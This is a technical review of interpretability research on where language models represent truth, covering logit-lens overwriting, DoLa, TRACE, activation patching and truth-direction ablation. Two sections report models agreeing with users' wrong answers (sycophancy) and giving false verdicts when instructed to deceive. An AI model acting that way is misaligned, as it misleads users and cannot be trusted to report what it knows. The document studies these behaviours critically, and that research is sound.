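The best-known evidence for overwriting comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, so that every positive review was marked negative and vice versa. They applied the logit lens at each layer of 11 models on 14 datasets. To correct for any bias in the lens towards one label across a dataset, they compared each label's probability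 with its median over that dataset.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. The table shows the results when Halawi and colleagues switched off the late layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX).

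| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear gain on average. Its 10.3-point gain is the share of items that changed from right at layer 16 to wrong at the end, minus the share that changed from wrong to right, so at least 10.3% of all items fit the definition of overwriting. This is stronger evidence than a collection of examples because it is calculated over every item, including those the full model got right.

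Halawi and colleagues also found a likely cause. Switching off only the late attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward steps left it at 38.0%. Some of these heads copy the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Removing the five strongest, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong examples and prompts with correct ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads using a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, separate from the 14 test datasets.

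It is less clear that the model "loses" anything here, because the examples define a task in which the wrong label is the expected one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a similar task, addition in which every answer is one too high, and concludes that models do both tasks in two steps, with the second building on the first. A model that has to answer 7 for 3 + 3 may need to compute 6 first, so a lens that decoded the 6 would have found an intermediate result.

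A control by Halawi and colleagues fits this reading. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early did no better than chance on film reviews. The early layers were apparently classifying reviews by the ordinary meaning of the labels, before the examples had much influence. Stopping at the layer where the curves split also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so part of the benefit is unrelated to false information.

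### A method that assumes the opposite

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the premise that late layers add facts. Their example is the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same through the layers, while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises towards the end. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown. If q_N is the last layer's prediction and q_M is an earlier layer's, each token gets the score:

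log(q_N / q_M)

For each token, the method picks as M the layer in a preset range whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, because a very small probability can still be very small after growing many times over.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both the earlier layer and the last layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratios are 1 and 4, so DoLa gives "Olympia" 80% of the probability the two share, although the last layer alone would have picked "Seattle". The same rule does harm when later layers overwrite a correct answer. If "Canberra" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while "Sydney" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratios are 0.5 and 3, and DoLa raises "Sydney" from 67% to 86% of their shared probability.

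Chuang and colleagues tested their method on four LLaMA models using TruthfulQA. MC1, the share of questions on which the best true answer outscored every false one, rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the 7B model, hardly moved in the 13B and 65B models, and fell from 31.7% to 30.5% in the 33B model. Open-ended answers improved more, with the share that were both truthful and informative rising from 26.9% to 40.8% in the 7B model. The method pushes further in the direction of the late layers, so it should have made the models worse if overwriting were the usual cause of these errors.

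### The search for a decisive layer

In *TRACE*, Ranade (2026) argues that both things happen, and that the right correction depends on how the candidate answers' scores change through the layers. TRACE needs no training. It applies the logit lens at every layer and scores each candidate by the average log probability of its tokens, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length.

The method first checks how many independent directions the contest between the candidates has. It subtracts the average score at each layer, takes the layers from the middle of the network to just before the last, and computes:

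d = (λ_1 + λ_2 + ...)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + ...)

Each eigenvalue λ measures how much the scores vary along one direction. If the same candidates gain and lose together at every layer, only one λ is above zero and d is 1. If the scores vary equally along two directions and no others, d is 2. With only two candidates, d is always 1, because only the difference between their scores matters.

When d is above 1.0015, TRACE looks for a decisive layer, the one where the leading candidate stands out most clearly:

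D_l = margin_l / (entropy_l + 0.1)

The margin is the gap between the top two candidates' scores, and the entropy is computed from the candidates' probabilities. For three candidates with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the margin is 2.08, the entropy is 0.64, and D is 2.8. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is 0.45. TRACE replaces the model's answer with the decisive layer's top candidate if the two differ, the last layer's prediction is uncertain, and the margin at some earlier layer in the window is at least 2.7 times the margin at the last layer.

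When d is at or below the threshold, TRACE uses one of two simpler corrections, depending on a number computed from the model's weights. In nine models it uses either t or 2b − t, where b is the final scores and t is the scores pooled from several depths. In the other six it uses the scores at layer 0 instead if the final scores are low.

Ranade tested 15 models with 1 to 120 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using the same settings throughout. MC1 improved in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average. A second measure, the total probability of the true answers, rose by 8.7 points. The table shows the MC1 results averaged over the models.

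| Benchmark | Candidates | MC1 before | MC1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Several | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| HaluEval, questions | 2 | 65.5% | 78.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 2 | 36.7% | 53.7% |

Most of this gain is weak evidence about overwriting. The two HaluEval benchmarks have two candidates per item, so the search for a decisive layer never runs on them. In 17 of the 30 HaluEval combinations, the uncorrected model also scored below the 50% expected by chance. Gemma-3-1B scored 30.2% on the summaries, so always choosing the other candidate would have scored 69.8%. TRACE reached 77.4%, but any correction that tends to reverse the ranking would score well here.

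The correction that returns to layer 0 is even harder to explain as the recovery of a lost answer. The hidden state at layer 0 is only the token's embedding, so scores computed from it can't reflect the question or the source text. They still raised Phi-4-Reasoning from 26.0% to 56.0% on the summaries, an improvement that must come from the wording of the candidates.

That leaves TruthfulQA. There TRACE used the decisive layer to change the answer on 37.4% of items, averaged over the models. When Ranade turned off the other corrections, the average gain over all 45 combinations was 2.1 points. Since HaluEval contributes nothing to this figure, the gain on TruthfulQA alone was about 6.3 points. Let a be the share of items that went from wrong to right and b the share that went from right to wrong. Then:

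a − b = 6.3%

a + b ≤ 37.4%

So a is between 6.3% and 21.9%, which means between 17% and 58% of the changes led to the true answer. At least 6.3% of the items fit the definition of overwriting, but at least 42% of the changes led to a false answer.

The paper's most detailed example is the question "What personality do people born in the Year of the Snake have?" The true answer is that zodiac signs have no correlation with personality, and the six false ones are stereotypes such as "cunning". All 15 models choose a stereotype at the last layer. TRACE corrects the answer in 12 of them, leaves it unchanged in two Gemma models, and switches to another false answer in a distilled DeepSeek model. In the 12 corrected models, the decisive layer ranges from layer 3 (in LLaMA-13B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-1B) to layer 31 (in Qwen3-30B). This range comes from one question, which Ranade picked because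 every model gets it wrong.

It would be surprising if an 80-layer model had already reasoned its way to rejecting astrology by layer 3. Lens readings from such early layers are unreliable, and the true answer is worded very differently from the other six. Another of Ranade's examples shows how wording can matter. In Qwen3-14B, the true answer to one TruthfulQA question leads at every layer from 0 to 39, and "21 years old" overtakes it only at the last layer. The lead at layer 0 can't reflect knowledge of the answer, since the model hasn't yet processed the question. Ranade tested TRACE's parts and settings extensively but didn't run a control that replaces the decisive layer with a random one.

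### Wrong answers and repeated looks

Starting from wrong answers favours a finding of overwriting. Suppose a middle layer and the last layer are each right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| | Last layer right | Last layer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer right | 36% | 24% |
| Middle layer wrong | 24% | 16% |

The late layers correct exactly as many errors as they introduce, so accuracy doesn't change after the middle layer. We can see this only by including the questions that the model got right. Among the wrong answers alone, the middle layer was right in 24 of every 40 cases (60%), which makes it look as if the model usually reaches the right answer and then loses it.

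A search through many layers adds to the problem. If a layer picked one of four candidates at random, it would pick a false one with probability 3/4. The chance that at least one of five independent layers picks the true answer is:

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%

With seven candidates, as in the zodiac question, the chance is still 54%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 32 layers give the true answer far fewer than 32 independent chances to lead, but they could plausibly give it five. A researcher who counts an answer as overwritten whenever the truth led at some layer could therefore find overwriting in three quarters of errors even if the layers contained no information.

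TRACE is less exposed to this than a simple count would be, because it chooses one layer by a rule that doesn't use the labels. It was right in 12 of 15 models, while a random choice among seven candidates would be right in about two. But the models aren't independent, because they were trained on similar text, and a quirk in the wording of one candidate could affect many of them in the same way.

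A fair test would choose the layer using separate data, include every question, and count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. It could also compare the chosen layer with a random one, and repeat the scoring without the question to see how much the wording of the answers alone explains. Halawi and colleagues come closest, since they report accuracy over all items and use the same layer for every dataset.

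The studies mostly report net changes, which don't show how often late layers correct an early error, because new errors can cancel out the corrections. With correct examples, GPT-J's late layers produced a net gain of 1.5 points, compared with a net loss of 10.3 with wrong ones. Ranade also applied the decisive-layer search to every item, including those with two candidates. Average MC1 was 3.1 points lower than for the uncorrected models, and 25 of the 45 combinations got worse. For the three benchmarks taken together, the last layer was therefore a better guide than the clearest earlier one. But late layers can cause a net loss even when nothing in the prompt is false. With correct examples, stopping at the layer where the curves split improved accuracy on most of the datasets that Halawi and colleagues used.

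### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Models often agree with a user who is wrong, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the option it named was always wrong. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

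They then followed the four options through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens, using a decision score that places each option between the lowest and the highest:

DS(x) = (l_x − min) / (max − min)

Here l_x is the option's logit. If the logits for A to D are 2, 5, 3 and 1, option A scores (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 and option B scores 1.

Up to about layer 10, neither the correct option nor the option the user favors stands out, whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct option pulls ahead if the prompt contains no opinion, while the user's option pulls ahead if it does and dominates from about layer 19.

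In Wang and colleagues' data, the correct option never gains a strong lead when the user has stated an opinion. The opinion seems to prevent the right answer from forming (the third case in the table of toy models) rather than overwrite it, although the paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge. But the curves are averages, so they could hide questions on which the correct option led for a few layers.

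The main control is the comparison with prompts that contain no opinion. Wang and colleagues also varied the user's claimed expertise, which changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Replacing "I believe" with "They believe" lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average. To test causation, they used activation patching to swap hidden states between runs with and without the opinion. This changed the answers in both directions, but they patched layer 32, the last layer in Llama. Swapping states there is close to swapping the answers themselves, so it can't show where the preference arose.

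*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a tuned lens to make a similar measurement, the logit of the unbiased answer minus the logit of the user's answer. It repeats the measurement as the model writes out its reasoning, so it can detect when an answer is lost between reasoning steps as well as between layers.

A lens can't show whether the truth remains somewhere in the hidden state. To test this, *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trains a probe at each layer to read the correct option from ordinary prompts, then freezes it and applies it to prompts in which a jury of other AI agents backs a wrong option. The table gives the results on 400 questions for five ways of presenting the jury. Onset is the start of the first run of at least three layers in which the lens shows the jury's influence. Requiring three layers guards against chance readings at a single layer.

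| Jury's verdict | Onset (layer) | Model held out | Frozen probe correct at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a tool, weak | 14 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| From a tool, strong | 16 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| From an assistant, strong | 17 | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| From an assistant, weak | 17 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Anonymous, strong | 17 | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The probe scores below the 25% expected from guessing, so it is systematically wrong. Its accuracy is close to the share of questions on which the model still gave the correct answer. At the last layer, the probe seems to read the answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is true. The hidden state may still encode the correct option, because a new probe might find it along another direction.

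*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that such a signal remains. In twelve open-weight models, the same attention heads detect a false statement and drive agreement with it. Probes trained on sycophancy also worked on lying, and they kept working after training designed to reduce sycophancy. The paper calls the user's error "registered-but-overridden". This is compatible with the first result, which concerns the option the model will choose, because a model can detect throughout that the user's claim is false without ever favoring the right answer.

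### Instructions to deceive

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements, with instructions to be honest, to be dishonest, or neither. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% with the honest instruction and 10% with the dishonest one. Some models followed the dishonest instruction less often, and Mistral-7B still judged 92% of these statements correctly under it.

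To locate the change, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They averaged each feature over a dataset and compared the averages for different instructions. In Llama, the honest and dishonest averages moved apart most sharply around layers 10 to 15. The honest and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

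The neutral prompt is a useful control, but it differs from the honest one by only a few words and calls for the same verdict. The dishonest prompt calls for the opposite verdict and contains words such as "deceptive" and "incorrectly". A harmless instruction to swap "True" and "False" might shift the features just as much. Averages over a dataset also mix true and false statements, so they can't show what happened to the model's judgement of any single statement.

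Long and colleagues also trained probes, which were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama. They conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers select the opposite word. The probes can't show whether this is right, because a separate probe was fitted for each instruction and trained to predict the verdict that the model had been told to give. Under the dishonest instruction, that verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The probe would be equally accurate whether the hidden state held only the truth or only the planned lie. Applying the honest probe to the dishonest prompts, as in the jury experiment, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Long and colleagues note that they ran no causal tests.

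### Signals that turn or fade

A passage that contradicts what a model learned in training might also overwrite its answer. In Adarsh and colleagues' angle measurements, such passages turned the difference between the true and false hidden states further in the late layers. To check whether a longer prompt alone caused this, they tried five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages that belong to other statements. At Llama's last layer, the contradicting passages turned the difference vector 13 to 22 degrees further than the irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with the model's training often turned it less than the irrelevant text did, and never more than 2 degrees further.

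However, the true and false hidden states didn't merge. In Llama, they were further apart at the last layer with a contradicting passage than without one. The size of the turn had no consistent relation to changes in the output probabilities. Adarsh and colleagues kept only statements that the model supported or refuted as instructed every time, so their data contain no failures that overwriting could explain. The turn shows that late layers continue to process the conflict, but it doesn't show that one answer replaces another.

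A signal can also weaken towards the output. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer a question correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the networks' AUROC on one set of questions peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. The peak came around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and around layer 28 in Gemma-3-4B, whose curve fluctuated more.

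Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token doesn't require it. They compared detectors at every layer but didn't test this explanation by intervening in the model. Their detector can work from the question alone, before the model answers, so its output is closer to an estimate of whether the model can answer correctly than to a particular answer. They add that it can't detect errors the model learned from incorrect training data. In those cases, the model may be confidently wrong at every layer and never represent the true answer.

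## Which layers does the model's answer depend on?

Probes and lenses only read hidden states, so they can't show which ones the answer depends on. That requires an intervention, usually activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another.

### Copying a hidden state between runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An experiment on layer 12 could have four steps:

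1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter saves its hidden states.
2. In the changed run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" and predicts "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" again, but after layer 12 the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one position with the saved one from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.
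4. The experimenter measures how far the output has moved from "Paris" back towards "Rome".

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position shows where the copied information affects the answer. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". The normalised effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

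effect = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the changed run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5/6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

The same patch looks stronger when measured by probability. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only options, the probability of "Rome" is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the changed run and 92% in the patched run, for an effect of 0.93. Counting only whether the top answer is right would give an effect of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each layer adds to the residual stream, and a given addition changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the difference was before. But a patch that merely damages the model until it can't choose between the two cities brings the logit difference to 0, which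 counts as an effect of (0 + 2)/6 = 0.33. Checking the two cities' scores separately would expose this.

### Restoring an answer and disrupting it

The experiment above restores the clean answer. An experimenter can also go the other way, copying a hidden state from the changed run into the clean run to see whether it disrupts the answer. Restoring (also called denoising) tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to bring the answer back, and disrupting (noising) tests whether the answer needs it. The results can differ. Suppose two components, A and B, both feed into a third that produces the answer:

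| Patch | The answer needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | No effect | The answer returns |
| Disrupt A alone | The answer breaks | No effect |

An experimenter who only restores would miss A in the first case, and one who only disrupts would miss it in the second.

A large effect from restoring a hidden state at layer 12 shows that the relevant information had reached that position by then, not that layer 12 computed it. The copied state contains everything that the earlier layers put into it. At the last position after the last layer, the effect is always 1, because the output step reads nothing else. The last-layer patching in the sycophancy experiment on Llama has this problem.

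Some components compensate only when another is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disrupting an attention head that normally adds 2 points to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6, and the head would seem less than a third as important as it is. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so disrupting them raises the logit difference.

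### Choosing the changed prompt

Patching can trace only information that differs between the two prompts:

| Changed prompt | What the patch traces |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Which landmark the prompt names |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of", against "in the city of" | Which property of the landmark the prompt asks for |

The Louvre and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so the first comparison can't find the components that recognise landmarks, even if the answer depends on them.

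An experimenter can add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Colosseum", instead of writing a second prompt. If there is slightly too little noise, the model can still give the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the output can change which parts of a model seem important. They recommend replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise, and give tentative evidence that some corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

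### Where a model retrieves a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of the noise method, which they call causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one hidden state at a time.

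Restoring states near the output at the prompt's last token necessarily had a strong effect. Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject, well before the end of the prompt, also had a strong effect. This second effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one hidden state recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss.

Meng and colleagues next tested whether the feed-forward or attention half of the layer was responsible. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored hidden states while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Hidden states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead did not produce this pattern. This suggests that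 the early hidden states matter because later feed-forward steps process them. Meng and colleagues propose that the middle feed-forward layers take in the subject and output its memorised properties, which attention later copies to the last token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when that copying happens. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero so that one cannot attend to the other. It complements causal tracing, which locates information, by showing when that information moves. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. They blocked attention over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

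When the last token couldn't attend to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore seems to receive information about ownership before information about Beats Music.

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's hidden state to see what it contained at that point. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across many subjects, the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose to nearly 50%. The share for the average of the subject's token embeddings was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The early feed-forward layers produced most of the increase.

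"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" concludes that recall has three steps. Early feed-forward layers add many properties of the subject at its last token, attention carries the relation to the end of the prompt, and upper attention heads then extract the property that matches the relation. This extraction appeared in about 70% of predictions. A probe that reads only the prompt's last token would miss the first step.

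The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may differ in other models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. GPT and Llama models followed the earlier pattern. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had more effect than restoring feed-forward outputs, and the effect was concentrated in one early layer. The Qwen and DeepSeek results aren't independent evidence, because the DeepSeek model in the main comparison is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

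Choe and colleagues' tests also disagreed with one another. Restoring the early attention outputs had a large effect, but holding them at their noisy values barely reduced the effect of restoring the hidden state. They suspect that the second test didn't suppress attention enough. When they then set attention outputs to zero over five layers at a time, they again found evidence that attention mattered. The disagreement could also arise because the model has backup paths, which would make attention sufficient but not necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting models, points out a problem with zeroing: it gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

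### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to rewrite facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes one feed-forward weight matrix so that, for example, the model completes the Space Needle prompt with "Paris". If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they calculated a normalised tracing effect at each layer, using probabilities and restoring the feed-forward outputs of five layers at a time. They then edited the same fact at different layers. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, they scored the edit by the share of the possible increase that it achieved:

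(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98 ≈ 0.90.

At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit scores each factor could explain:

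| Information used to predict the edit score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% must come mostly from the failures at the last layer. But they found the same with scores that test paraphrased prompts and unrelated facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Adding the tracing effect to the layer as a predictor never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

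The experiment shows that a layer whose hidden states carry a fact is not necessarily the layer to edit. It also weakens the reverse argument, that successfully editing a layer proves the fact was there. It does not refute the tracing results, because a hidden state can carry a fact at layer 15 even if changing the weights at layer 6 is enough to override it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that it happens to be in some of them.

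Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also found that models recall facts through several redundant paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons still represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be interpretable even when it is spread across many neurons.

### Patching true and false statements

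Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where a model represents the truth of a whole statement. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, a true one ("The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE") and a false one about Hanoi, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the last statement true. They copied each hidden state from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

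Three groups of hidden states moved the answer towards "TRUE":

| Position | What the hidden states probably hold |
|---|---|
| The city name | Which city the statement is about |
| The last word of the statement and the period | Information about the statement as a whole, perhaps its truth |
| The end of the prompt | The answer the model is about to give |

Applying the logit lens to the last group gives tokens such as "true" and "TRUE", so these states already contain the model's answer. The middle group is the interesting one because it comes after the model has read the whole claim and before it prepares an answer. At the period, this group extends up to layer 15, the layer Marks and Tegmark probe. They found that the largest Llama-2 model gathers information at the punctuation less consistently.

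The experiment shows that the answer depends on something in those states that differs between the two statements, but this may be the match between "Toronto" and "Canada" rather than truth. The labelled examples before the statement also matter because they prepare the model to judge it. The probes read plain statements without any examples, and Poulis and colleagues found that a question placed before a statement can rotate the truth direction. A layer that matters for an explicit verdict might therefore play a different role in ordinary text.

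### What a probe's verdict depends on

Interventions can also test what a probe's output depends on. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes that detect wrong answers, using 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They asked whether a probe's output depends on information from the question, such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?" when the answer is "Columbia".

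They first measured how sensitive the probe was to attention from the answer to the key words of the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital". The sensitivities fell into two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They then used attention knockout to block later tokens from attending to the key words in every layer up to the probed layer. They called an example question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

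Sorting the examples this way guarantees some difference between the groups on the knockout test, so the other tests are stronger evidence. In one, Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question but kept the answer. For example, "What is the capital of Texas?" might then come before "Columbia". They used only answers that had been right, so the swap should normally make them wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often on question-anchored examples than on answer-anchored ones. Replacing random words had less effect in both groups. In another test, they gave the model only the answer, without the question. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

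If a probe gives the same output for "Columbia" whether the question is about South Carolina or Texas, it can't be checking the answer against the question. It may be detecting differences in how a model writes when it is guessing. This fits the findings that the models answered question-anchored examples correctly more often, and that these examples tended to involve better-known people, places and things. For obscure subjects, a probe may therefore have to rely on how the answer looks.

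A second probe could predict which group an example belonged to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for the three models in the main comparison. Luo and colleagues describe this as self-awareness in the model. A simpler explanation is that hidden states differ between famous and obscure subjects, which would be enough for the probe to separate the groups.

The distinction is useful for detection in any case. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and combined the two probes according to the predicted group. Another method strengthened or weakened the attention from answer to question before applying the probe to the hidden state. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

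| Dataset | Ordinary probe | Two combined probes | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.887 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| HotpotQA | 0.822 | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.791 |

All these experiments measured the probe's output after the model had written its answer. They show where the probe's information comes from, but not which hidden states made the model answer "Columbia".

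### Adding a truth direction

Patching a whole hidden state copies everything in it. To test whether the model uses a particular truth direction, an experimenter has to change the hidden state along that direction alone.

Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average hidden state for false statements would give the same probe output as the average for true statements. They added it to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones, at the layers and end-of-statement positions that patching had identified. The table gives the normalised effect on the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", where 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones or, after subtraction, true ones like false ones.

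| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Plausible and implausible text, logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
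| Plausible and implausible text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean directions had far more effect on the model's answer than the logistic directions, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict whether its direction can change the answer.

In the last row, a direction from the plausible and implausible texts, which contain no factual claims, moved the 13B model's verdict on false statements by 0.70. This may have worked because plausibility and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish dataset. Still, the result shows that a large effect isn't enough to identify a direction as the model's representation of truth.

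### Removing a truth direction

Addition shows that a direction can push the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, and removal is the more direct test. If u is the truth direction, scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each hidden state h with:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The product h · u is the hidden state's position along u, and subtracting (h · u)u sets that position to zero. With u = (1, 0, 0), the hidden state (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). In a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, this leaves the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to u unchanged. Patching would replace all 4,096 entries with values from another run.

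The toy models from earlier show the effect this difference can have. In both, t holds the truth of the statement, but only model A's last layer uses it. A third model, C, has two copies of the truth signal, t and t*. Its last layer adds 1 to v if the sum of the copies is positive and subtracts 1 if the sum is negative. All three models give a true statement an 88% chance of "TRUE". The table shows this probability after each intervention on the middle layer.

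| Intervention | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove t | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Copy the whole hidden state from a false statement | 12% | 88% | 12% |

Removing t doesn't change model C's answer, even though the answer depends entirely on truth, because the second copy is enough. So if removing t doesn't change a model's answer, the model may not use truth, as in model B, or it may also represent truth along another direction, as in model C. Patching the whole state distinguishes the two models but can't identify which direction is responsible.

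Role-play is a natural test, because a model playing Aristotle may assert that the sun orbits the earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used linear truth probes to study whether role-play changes only the output or also what the model represents as true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, removed the truth directions to test whether the answer depends on what such probes detect.

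Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the false statements that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The probe readings on these statements also shifted towards "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the change in the answers by only 0% to 13%, whereas it should have undone most of the change if the answers depended on those directions.

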